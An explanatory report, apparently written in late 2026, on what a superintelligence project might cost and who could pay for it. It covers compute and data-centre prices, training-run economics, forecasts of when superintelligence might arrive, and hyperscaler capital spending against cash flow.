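# Who could pay for superintelligence, and what a race between wealthy states could lead to

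## What is a superintelligence project, and what does it mean to afford one?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. Nobody has built it. A superintelligence project is an organised private or public effort to build it. Frontier labs, the companies or divisions that train the most capable AI models, are the closest to having one. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Training takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, and their cost is the main reason only a few companies and states could pay for such a project.

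Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive work, is a lower bar than superintelligence. Definitions of both vary. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists several definitions of AGI that forecasters use. One requires a system that could do most human professions as well as a typical person, and another requires a measurable effect on the whole economy. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, sets AGI at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. It defines superintelligence as a system that would reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who had ten years to work on a single problem, and would need perhaps a tenth of the time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's older definition, quoted in *AI as IA* (2025), requires only an intellect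 that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest.

A system that outperforms any single expert might cost far less than one that outperforms a whole research field, so a cost estimate for superintelligence means little unless readers know which definition it uses.

### Why a state might want one

Taken literally, the DeepMind bar means 20,000 experts working on one problem for a decade, which would cost $40 billion in salaries at an assumed $200,000 a year each. A state with a superintelligence could use it on that problem and then on the next. It could also run many copies at once, because operators can copy a digital system exactly, including everything it has learned, as Genewein and colleagues point out. Each extra copy would need more chips, but not the decades it takes to raise and educate another team of experts. RAND, the American policy research organisation,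 lists economic productivity, military capability, national power and faster science among the expected returns from AI.

Fear of a rival is another motive, and the historical record suggests that it makes governments more willing to spend than the promise of wealth does. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, a 2009 Congressional Research Service study for the US Congress, compares three large American efforts. Scientists pressed for the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, because they feared that Germany might get there first. Congress funded the Apollo moon programme in 1961, after the Soviet Union put the first human in space. The energy research programmes of the 1970s responded to a threat that was mostly economic. President Carter called that effort the "moral equivalent of war", but it peaked at a quarter of the share of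 national income that each of the other two reached. All three cases fit the pattern, though three are too few to prove much.

The same fear already shapes discussion of AI. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) expects the race between the United States and China to intensify along with their wider rivalry. A RAND study compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties who cannot trust each other both make the choice that leaves them worse off. Each country may rush because slowing down could give the other a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough to impose its will on all rivals. This fear can drive spending whether or not such an advantage is attainable.

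### What the money buys

Most of the money buys compute, the computing power that a lab uses to develop and run its models. A training run is the computation that produces one model, and engineers measure its size by the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Turning dollars into FLOP is a matter of multiplication. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, put the performance of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, at about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second for each dollar of its cost. They assume that a real training run gets about 40% of that theoretical speed. A billion dollars' worth of H100s, running for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), would then perform

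10⁹ × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 7.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

or between three and four times the total for GPT-4. Newer chips do better per dollar, but the method stays the same.

Published prices for AI models differ so widely because the chips are still there after the hundred days of training. The billion dollars is capital expenditure, money that buys lasting assets such as chips, buildings and power plants. If the owner writes the chips off evenly over four years, as Berg and Ho do in their accounting, a hundred days uses up about 7% of their value. One person can therefore say that the model cost $70 million in chips and another that it took a billion-dollar cluster, and both are right. The larger number usually matters more for who can afford a project, because someone has to raise the billion dollars before training starts.

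Running costs are what a project pays year after year: electricity, salaries, maintenance, and rent on any chips that belong to someone else.

Builders describe data centres by their electrical power, in gigawatts (GW). One large nuclear reactor supplies about 1 GW, and New York City uses 5.7 GW on average. A server with eight H100 chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, and cooling and other overheads add about a tenth, so a gigawatt can run roughly 700,000 of these chips. Power plants can take years to build, but they cost far less than the chips they supply. For a hypothetical national project with a 7.4 GW cluster, Berg and Ho estimate that enough gas-fired generation would cost about $8 billion, while hardware would cost an average of about $230 billion a year.

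Labs also need staff and enough resources to continue after failed attempts. Before the final training run, they carry out smaller experiments and trial runs to test whether a design still works at a larger scale. Afterwards, they need computing for inference, which is the work of answering users' requests. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, has split the 2025 expenses of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, into similar categories.

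| Expenses, millions of US dollars | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for research and training | 4,100 (42%) | 142 (45%) | 183 (59%) |
| Compute for serving users | 2,700 (28%) | 38 (12%) | 9 (3%) |
| Staff | 2,900 (30%), with other costs | 48 (15%) | 72 (23%) |
| Other | in the row above | 86 (27%) | 48 (15%) |
| Total | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

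The Anthropic column is an estimate based on company projections that the news site The Information reported in December 2025. The other two come from the documents that MiniMax and Z.ai published when they listed their shares. The amounts are a year old and AI budgets grow fast, so the proportions are more useful than the amounts. Research and training compute is the biggest item in all three columns. Serving users ranges from 3% to 28%. A state that wanted superintelligence for its own ministries and laboratories would have no paying customers, but it would still have to pay to run the copies that do the work.

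A lab that rents chips records the rent as a running cost, while the chips' owner has already recorded their purchase as capital expenditure. The owner is often a hyperscaler, a company such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet or Meta that owns data centres on the largest scale. Adding the lab's compute bill to the hyperscaler's investment therefore counts the same chips twice.

### Three tests of affordability

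"Can they afford it?" has at least three meanings, and a funder can pass on one and fail badly on another.

One measure of affordability is yearly spending as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. For comparison, the Manhattan Project cost about 0.4% of US GDP in its peak year, according to the Congressional Research Service. NASA's spending reached about 0.8% at the height of the Apollo moon programme, according to Berg and Ho. That figure covers all of NASA's work; Apollo alone peaked at 0.4%.

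The 0.8% figure may be somewhat high. The Congressional Research Service puts NASA's 1966 budget at $4.5 billion, including $3.0 billion for Apollo. If $3.0 billion was 0.4% of GDP, then $4.5 billion was about 0.6%. BEA, the US government's economic statistics bureau, puts the budget at $5 billion, which is still less than 0.8% of GDP. The 0.8% figure is still usable as a generous estimate of what a rich country has paid for a technological race in peacetime.

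The latest IMF estimates, in the October edition of *World Economic Outlook* (2026), put US GDP for 2026 at $32.64 trillion. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026) sets that figure beside those of other countries. For the United States, an Apollo-sized effort, at 0.8% of GDP, would cost about $261 billion a year, and a Manhattan-sized one about $131 billion. The United Arab Emirates is small and very rich per person, but its GDP is about $661 billion, so 0.8% comes to only $5.3 billion. To match the American Apollo-sized sum, it would have to spend nearly 40% of its GDP every year. Because chips cost about the same everywhere, what a country can afford depends on the total size of its economy, and high income per person hardly helps.

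A share of GDP measures how much effort a country has been willing to make, but not the dollar cost of a bomb, a moon landing or a superintelligence. The entire Manhattan Project cost $22 billion over five years in 2008 dollars, far less than 0.4% of American GDP for 2026 alone. Early estimates may also be a poor guide to cost. The Manhattan Project's first budget was about $148 million, but it ended up costing $2.2 billion in the dollars of the time, about fifteen times as much.

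Governments also pay out of budgets, and GDP is a poor guide to how much a budget can cover. The Manhattan Project and Apollo both peaked at 0.4% of GDP, but the Congressional Research Service puts Apollo's peak share of federal spending at 2.2%, more than twice the Manhattan Project's 1%.

In a second sense, a funder can afford a project if it can pay for it from wealth it already has. A sovereign wealth fund (an investment fund owned by a state) or a company with a large cash reserve can spend far more in one year than the national income test would allow. Ignoring investment returns, a small state with a $1 trillion fund could spend $50 billion a year for twenty years or $250 billion a year for four. But it can spend the money only once, and part of the fund will be in buildings, infrastructure and company stakes that it can't sell quickly at a good price. This test matters much more than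 the first for the Emirates and similar countries, and a funder that relies on it has to care a great deal about how long the project will last.

The remaining option is to borrow against future revenue, or to sell shares to investors who expect that revenue. Frontier labs already do this. On the projections that Epoch AI used, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025 on revenue of $4.5 billion, and needed outside money to cover the difference. A government repays its lenders out of taxes, which it collects whether or not the project works, but a lab repays out of sales of AI, so its credit depends on the success of the technology it is borrowing to build. A bad year on the stock market can also cut off a lab's funding long before anyone knows whether the technology would have worked.

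All three tests get harder over time. Genewein and colleagues estimate that investment in AI compute has grown about 2.5-fold a year for the past decade. At that rate, a programme that starts at 0.1% of a country's GDP passes 0.8% in a little over two years, unless the economy grows with it. Buying one large cluster therefore doesn't show that a state can stay in the race.

### Paying, owning and controlling

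Parker, Miller and Levaunt (2025), in *Who Could Fund Future Artificial Intelligence Development?*, sort possible futures by who pays for training AI models, though whoever pays is not necessarily in charge. They report that some people want governments to pool national and even global resources, partly to gain a first-mover advantage, while others think private investors may well raise enough alone.

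Congress paid for the atomic bomb but knew almost nothing about it. The Secretary of War discouraged members who asked questions or wanted to visit the sites. In February 1944, more than a year after the work began, congressional leaders gave the War Department what amounted to a "blank check" while they "remained completely in the dark", in the words of the Congressional Research Service. The Army ran the project, and the president decided how to use the bomb.

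Shares give their owner a claim on profits and sometimes a vote. In January 2023 Microsoft announced a $10 billion partnership with OpenAI, the largest in the AI industry up to then according to *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). Later investors put in money at a valuation of $300 billion. At that valuation, $10 billion would buy about 3% of the company, and the $5.3 billion that the Emirates could raise on the Apollo yardstick would buy less than 2%. A stake of that size might be an excellent investment and might come with promises about where the next data centre will be built, but it is very unlikely to include the right to halt a training run.

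Controlling a superintelligence project means being able to start and stop training, decide who may use the model and for what, and hold the weights, the file of numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. Contracts, company charters, national law and the location of the machines all help to decide who has these powers. So does physical security, because a thief who copies the weights gets the model without paying for the training. A funder with all these powers over the project could still face loss of control over the AI itself, a situation in which humans can no longer direct, correct or stop the system.

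Governments, unlike other funders, can gain control of a project without buying anything. A state can license training runs, forbid exports or requisition equipment inside its borders. The US government can already use the Defense Production Act to put its own orders ahead of other customers'. A foreign fund may therefore pay for much of a data centre in Texas and still have less say than the US government over what runs there.

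## How much money and time would it take?

The cost of superintelligence can't be calculated directly because nobody knows how much computing it would take. But company filings and outside estimates give a fair picture of what labs pay for compute in 2026 and how fast that spending is growing. If one lab's spending keeps growing as it has, its total would reach about $200 billion by the end of 2027. If the work takes until 2040, the total would pass $12 trillion, even if yearly spending stops growing in 2029.

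### What compute costs in late 2026

A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip, and another $0.9 billion a year to run, according to a May 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Most of the running cost is electricity. Epoch AI assumes that the servers draw 71% of their maximum power on average, that cooling and other overheads add 14%, and that a kilowatt-hour costs 8.34 cents. Over the 8,760 hours of a year, that gives

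1,000,000 kW × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 × $0.0834 ≈ $590 million.

Epoch AI converts the upfront cost of the site into a yearly payment, like a mortgage, so that it can be added to the running costs. If an asset lasts *n* years and investors want a return of *r* a year, each dollar spent on it costs *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)⁻ⁿ) dollars a year. That comes to 24 cents for servers and networking and 13 cents for buildings, which last longer. The whole site then costs $8.5 billion a year. Doubling electricity prices would raise that total by only about 7%. The lifespan of the chips matters much more. The yearly cost is about $13 billion if they last three years and $7 billion if they last seven.

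Other published figures per gigawatt can look contradictory because some are based on the power used by the computing equipment and others on the power used by the whole facility. The $38 billion figure is based on the computing equipment alone. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, but closer to $30 billion per gigawatt for the whole facility, since cooling and other equipment use part of the supply.

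Frontier labs rent most of their compute, and their bills have grown quickly. Anthropic spent $9.863 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Sacra, a company that researches private firms. That is more than it spent on them in the first half of the year, and slightly more than its total spending in 2025, including staff. Epoch AI estimates that this expense has grown about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023.

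Some of the increase came from buying compute in a hurry. About $5.0 billion of the quarter's compute came under short-term contracts, which cost much more than multi-year ones, according to the company's share-sale filing, as reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic expects to replace this compute with cheaper long-term capacity, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The company has committed to spending about $895.4 billion, most of it in future years and nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure.

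OpenAI also plans to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple what it spent in 2025, according to testimony by its president, Greg Brockman, cited in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI had 1.9 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, and outside forecasts put it at 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026. If capacity grows evenly over the year, it will average about 3.7 GW, so OpenAI would spend roughly $13.5 billion per gigawatt, compared with $8.5 billion for an owner. The comparison is crude, but it makes sense that renting costs more, because cloud companies want a profit and chip rental prices rose about 30% from the start of 2026 to May.

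These bills cover everything the labs do with their chips, including serving customers. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A year earlier, research had the larger share.

### The final training run is a small part of the bill

Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development and $1.8 billion on serving users. The final training runs of the models it released, including GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, cost only about $500 million.

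Even that number is rough. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI multiplied the size of the cluster (40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips) by the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and the rental price ($1.50 to $3 per chip-hour). The lowest values give a cost of $130 million, and the highest give $1.2 billion. Neither extreme is likely, but outsiders can't estimate the cost of even a famous model to within a factor of two or three.

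The other 90% of the research bill went toward working out what to train. Besides its trial runs, a lab uses existing models to write training data for new ones, and it trains models it never releases. To check whether OpenAI was unusual, Denain and Wu (2026) calculated the same ratio for MiniMax and Z.ai in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

| Developer | Compute spending on research and development | Share spent on final training runs |
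|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, October 2024–September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024–June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

About 40% of MiniMax's training compute went into a single video model, and Denain and Wu are very unsure what that model cost. Without it, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%. The shares are also measured in dollars, and experiments leave chips idle more often than a carefully planned final run does, so the final run's share of the computation is larger than its share of the spending.

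The 10% figure comes from only three companies, which is too few to establish a general rule. But if a model is reported to have "cost $500 million to train", creating it probably cost four to ten times that much.

### How past cost forecasts have held up

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated the training costs of 45 models, each among the ten largest by training compute when it was released, and found that costs had grown 2.4-fold a year. The estimates included energy and the share of the hardware's value that each training run used up. Epoch AI also projected that the hardware behind the most expensive model would cost $140 billion by 2030. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, told Fortune (2024) that the projection was "a naive extrapolation based on historical data".

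Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, revises the growth rate of training costs upwards to 3.5-fold a year and puts that of training compute at fivefold. The cost of the most expensive known run has grown more slowly than both the earlier estimate and this one. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* follows this record in Epoch AI's database up to July 2026 and finds that it has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4, to hundreds of millions of dollars. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so the record has about doubled each year. At 2.4-fold a year it would have grown about 18-fold, and at 3.5-fold about 65-fold.

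Missing data may explain part of the gap, since labs rarely publish their costs and the database covers only some models. But labs also found a cheaper way to improve their models. A model first learns from a huge amount of text, which is called pre-training, and post-training then shapes how it uses what it has learned. Until 2024, labs typically used a hundred times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. Then they learned to train models to reason through problems step by step, which made post-training much more effective. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the new methods let a lab cut pre-training about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a lab that spends $2 million on post-training now needs only $20 million of pre-training, instead of $200 million, to get the same performance.

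That is how GPT-5 could outperform GPT-4.5 on many tasks while probably using less training compute. But OpenAI's overall spending on research compute was still on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, because the new methods needed a lot of experimentation. The cost of the final training runs alone didn't reflect this increase.

The same change affected a forecast by the blogger Scott Alexander. In a 2024 post on Astral Codex Ten, he estimated that training cost $40,000 for GPT-2, $4 million for GPT-3 and $100 million for GPT-4. For GPT-5 he used a figure of $2.5 billion, from an estimate he called "extremely unreliable". On these figures, each model cost 25 to 100 times as much as the last. If each later model cost 30 times as much as the one before, GPT-6 would cost $75 billion and GPT-7 $2 trillion.

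OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and has published no cost for it. Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, did say that the company had pre-trained it on more than 100,000 chips in Texas and that it was OpenAI's largest training project so far, according to 吕 (2026), in *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*, an article for the Chinese business news site Yicai. Suppose the run took 165 days at $3 per chip-hour, the top of the ranges for GPT-4.5:

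100,000 × 165 × 24 × $3 ≈ $1.2 billion.

Newer chips rent for more, "more than 100,000" could mean many more, and post-training adds to the cost. Tripling the result to allow for this gives $3.6 billion, about a twentieth of the forecast. Buying the cluster outright would also cost well below the forecast, at $10 billion for 100,000 chips, assuming a generous $100,000 per chip including its share of the building.

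So $75 billion was far too high for the model that OpenAI called GPT-6. But Alexander had deliberately tied his forecast to a full generation of progress, whatever name the company chose. Each of OpenAI's earlier generations used about 100 times more training compute than the one before. The hypothetical 165-day run would use about 27 times GPT-4's total on H100-speed chips running at 40% of their peak, and perhaps 50 to 80 times on newer chips. Judging by compute, Astra looks like less than one generation beyond GPT-4, and nobody has yet paid for the model whose cost Alexander forecast.

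The forecast was also wrong about what a given amount of money would buy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and helped to solve long-standing open problems. Alexander expected progress to depend on ever larger training runs, but much of it came from better methods. The $75 billion turned out to be closer to a leading lab's yearly compute bill than to the cost of one model.

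### When might superintelligence arrive?

Forecasters gave very different dates in November 2026, partly because they were forecasting different things.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Likely during 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Shane Legg | "Minimal AGI" | About 65% before 2028 |
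| Ege Erdil | AI better than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Even odds by 2040 |

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*. Its first milestone is the "superhuman AI researcher". Under the definition in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a lab has reached this milestone when it would rather fire all its human researchers and keep the AI than employ the best human researchers in the world with no AI. Such an AI is superhuman in one field, the research that produces better AI. The group's second milestone covers nearly all tasks and comes close to superintelligence, but it is still well below the bar that Genewein and colleagues set, at which one system beats tens of thousands of coordinated experts.

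Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65% chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028, Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Minimal AGI means roughly an AI that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. Even if Legg is right, superintelligence could still be years away.

Erdil, an AI researcher, gave the later estimates in a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI improves AI faster and faster. Full automation usually includes physical work, which would need huge numbers of robots as well as capable software, so superintelligence could arrive well before it. Erdil's median of 2040 for full automation is therefore not a forecast for superintelligence, but it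 is a reasonable stand-in if the last steps are slow. Erdil and the AI Futures Project do disagree, however. On the closest thing they have to a shared question, Erdil gives a 20% chance before 2029, while the AI Futures Project gives 35–65% for a deadline one year earlier.

The AI Futures Project had changed its views considerably within a few months. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the project's forecasts had hardly changed. Then METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer from this that AI is speeding up Anthropic's progress 1.7-fold. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup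 that large by November.

They projected the new rate forward in several ways. A straight-line extension of recent progress put the superhuman researcher in July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's own figures on how much of its research it has automated gave late 2027, and staff reports of how much AI helps them gave the middle of 2028. Their full model, adjusted to fit the new estimate, gave February 2027. These results agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, because several of them rest on data from the same company. The speed-up they build on is also uncertain, since METR would not have been surprised by a true value anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3-fold. And three months ago the model gave the present situation less than a 4% chance, so there is little reason yet to trust its forecast for next year.

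However, most of the simple projections leave out any further speed-up from automation, so progress may be faster than they predict. All the 2027 dates assume that nobody deliberately slows down.

### An illustrative bill

A date and a growth rate are enough to roughly estimate total spending. For example, a project could spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, as OpenAI plans to, and triple its spending every year, as OpenAI has recently done.

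| Year | Spending that year | Total since the start of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| 2027 | $150 billion | $200 billion |
| 2028 | $450 billion | $650 billion |
| 2029 | $1.35 trillion | $2 trillion |

If annual spending reaches $1 trillion in 2029 and stays there, the project will have spent about $12.7 trillion by the end of 2040. That total is $650 billion through the end of 2028 plus $1 trillion in each of the next twelve years.

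If superintelligence arrives on the AI Futures Project's dates, it would therefore cost about $200 billion, and if it arrives in 2040, it would cost more than sixty times as much. Any plausible error in the price of a gigawatt would change the total far less, so a funder's estimate depends mostly on the arrival date.

The growth rate matters nearly as much. Doubling each year instead of tripling lowers the total at the end of 2029 to $750 billion, and quadrupling raises it to $4.25 trillion. The starting figure also includes the cost of serving OpenAI's customers. A state that wanted only the research might need just half that amount, at least until it had something worth running on a large scale. Staff and other costs would add to all these totals.

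A very rich country could afford the early totals. In 2027 the project would cost $150 billion, slightly more than the $131 billion a year that a Manhattan-sized effort would cost in the American economy of 2026. By 2028 it would cost $450 billion, well above the $261 billion for an Apollo-sized effort. The project would need a trillion dollars a year, about 3% of US GDP, for twelve years in a row, far more than the Apollo program's sustained spending.

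A project spending a trillion dollars a year would also take up a large share of the industry's capacity. Goldman Sachs expects the whole industry to invest about $7.6 trillion in AI compute, data centres and power from 2026 to 2031, according to R&D World. The illustrative project would have spent $3.65 trillion by then. Its spending isn't directly comparable with investment, because the rent it pays includes the owner's profit, but it would be using something like half of what Goldman expects everyone to build.

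### Why fourfold growth can't last

OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, faster than its spending, because chips improved. A lab can grow like this for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. At the end of 2025, the five leading labs together had the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's central estimates. The world had around 16 million in operation, so the five labs used slightly less than 40%.

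Epoch AI illustrates how quickly the spare capacity could run out. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple it every year, while the world's total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year, doubling in about two and a half years and passing 80% after five. From then on, the two labs can grow only as fast as the world adds chips.

Adding chips faster would take an enormous amount of money. Investment in AI chips and data centres is close to $1 trillion a year, nearly 1% of everything the world produces. AI chips deliver about 49% more performance per dollar each year, so for compute to grow fourfold each year, spending must grow by a factor of 4 ÷ 1.49, or about 2.7. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, annual spending would reach $7 trillion in 2029, $19 trillion in 2030 and $52 trillion in 2031, compared with a world economy of about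 $128 trillion in 2026.

No society is going to spend 40% of its income on data centres while the rest of the economy stays as it is, so Epoch AI concludes that such growth could continue only if AI started to speed up economic growth dramatically. That might happen if the AI Futures Project's dates hold. AI that could do nearly all expert work by 2028 could make the world much richer, but it would have to do so fast enough to pay for the next round of chips. Those chips also need factories and power plants that take years to build.

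The slowdown may already be visible in the supply figures. The computing power of all AI chips sold has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. In June, the largest hyperscalers were on course to invest $770 billion in 2026 and just over $1 trillion in 2027, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). That is growth of about a third or somewhat more, far below 2.7-fold.

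AI progress would continue even if compute grew more slowly. A lab with a flat budget can still buy better chips every year and keep its old ones running. If chip performance per dollar kept improving by 49% a year, a dollar in 2040 would buy about eighty times as much computing as a dollar in 2029. Eleven more years of that trend is a lot to assume. Still, the illustrative project would get far more computing for its trillion at the end than at the beginning.

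### Why the bill could fall, above all for followers

Cheaper chips are the most predictable saving. If performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, the chip cost of a given amount of computing halves every 1.7 years, so a training run that needs $1 billion of computing today would need about $140 million of it in five years. But the improvement comes in jumps. Epoch AI found almost no improvement up to the middle of 2024, and then performance per dollar roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Buyers also don't always see the benefit. Rental prices rose in 2026 even though chips were improving, because so many labs wanted them at once.

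Better algorithms can save more than better chips, as the tenfold cut in pre-training showed, but nobody can plan when they will arrive. They also make finished models cheaper to run. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing could therefore do nearly 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier.

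AI could find some of the next improvements itself. OpenAI's researchers have recently been doubling their use of coding agents roughly every month, measured at the prices OpenAI charges customers. In the extreme case, AI systems doing research improve the algorithms so quickly that AI becomes far more capable on existing chips, which forecasters call a software-only singularity. In a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, which Lifland and colleagues cite, superintelligence arrives about a year after November 2026 if this process takes off. The total cost would then be near the low end of the illustrative range. But AI systems doing research also run on chips, and need more for their experiments. They could just as easily make research compute more valuable and lead labs to buy more of it.

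Frontier labs have so far spent their savings on further progress, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, but a follower can keep more of them. Denain and Wu point out that if about 90% of a leader's research compute goes into finding out what works, a competitor that already knows the answer can skip much of the search. OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and about $500 million on final training runs. A perfect imitator would have needed only the $500 million, or perhaps $225 million if it had waited two years for better chips. One that needed three attempts would have spent $1.5 billion, less than a third of what OpenAI spent.

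Labs that are behind learn from published papers, rumours, and studying how a rival's model behaves. They can also train on that model's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges with its Claude models for this purpose. Sometimes just knowing that something is possible helps, because a lab can then stop splitting its money among many other approaches.

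If copying were as easy as this suggests, followers should spend a larger share of their research compute on final runs than leaders do. MiniMax does, but only because of the video model, whose cost is very uncertain. Z.ai's share, 12.3%, is close to OpenAI's. The evidence is inconclusive, as Denain and Wu say, because Z.ai may have had to work out a lot for itself, or it may have used the compute it saved by copying for its own experiments.

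The time lag is better evidence that followers can spend less than leaders. Epoch AI found that in the first months of 2026 the best open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by about four months on its general index of capabilities. In October the gap in hacking skills was six to seven months, and the leading open model was Z.ai's. Z.ai's research compute budget was about a twenty-fifth of OpenAI's, though these budgets are from an earlier period. A cheap model can also match an expensive one on tests and still be worse at real work. Even so, a gap of months is small given such a large difference in spending.

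Theft could shorten the gap further. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the weights as well, if an American lab built one soon. Followers would still need chips to run the model, whether they stole it or built their own. Epoch AI estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million frontier agents at once. Whoever owns more of those chips can run more copies, even if everyone has the same model.

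## How much of it can private companies pay for?

Four American hyperscalers (Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta) plan to invest about $730 billion in 2026. That is 2.2% of US GDP, nearly three times the cost of an Apollo-sized programme. Private money could probably pay for one superintelligence project through 2027, and perhaps through 2028 if investors put in much more. But three of the four companies now spend more cash than their businesses bring in, and frontier labs depend on lenders and suppliers who are counting on future AI sales.

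### What the hyperscalers are spending

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the four companies' combined capital expenditure at just over $210 billion for July to September 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Since January, three of them have raised their plans for the year, and Microsoft's is well above Fitzgerald's estimate from that month.

| Company | Spent, July–September 2026 | Plan for 2026, in January | Plan for 2026, in October |
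|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $210 billion | $640 billion or more | $720–740 billion |

By the end of September they had spent a little over $515 billion, so more than $200 billion of the 2026 total had not yet been spent. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion in October because other companies were late in delivering capacity to it, not because it lacked money, and its finance chief said that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

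Plans for 2027 are vaguer. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more", Alphabet expects a significant increase, and Meta has given no range, according to *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (EconoTimes, 2026). Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a trillion dollars between them. Melissa Otto, an analyst at S&P Global, expects total investment in technology infrastructure to rise from $790 billion in 2026 to $1.2 trillion in 2027, according to *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026).

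### Spending has overtaken cash flow

Operating cash flow is the cash a business brings in after paying its running costs. Subtracting capital expenditure gives free cash flow, which a company can save, pay to shareholders or use to repay debt. The four hyperscalers' combined free cash flow was $209 billion in the year to September 2025 and $62 billion a year later.

Amazon has outspent its operating cash flow by the widest margin. In the twelve months to September 2026, its operating cash flow was $168.3 billion and its free cash flow was minus $42.4 billion, according to Amazon (2026). Its net capital expenditure was therefore about $211 billion, or 125% of operating cash flow. Meta's free cash flow was minus $2.1 billion for the third quarter, which implies that it spent about 106% of its operating cash flow. Microsoft's cash flow, by contrast, beat forecasts while rivals turned to the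 capital markets, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026).

Alphabet made a profit of $26.2 billion in the same quarter, but its operations brought in $9.1 billion less cash than it invested. It writes off its servers over about six years, so most of the $51.4 billion it invested hasn't yet reduced its profits. Depreciation reduced them by only $8.4 billion. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, calculates that capital expenditure was 121% of operating cash flow. Alphabet raised $28.7 billion by issuing notes, a form of debt, and $12.4 billion by selling new shares, for a total of more than four times the shortfall.

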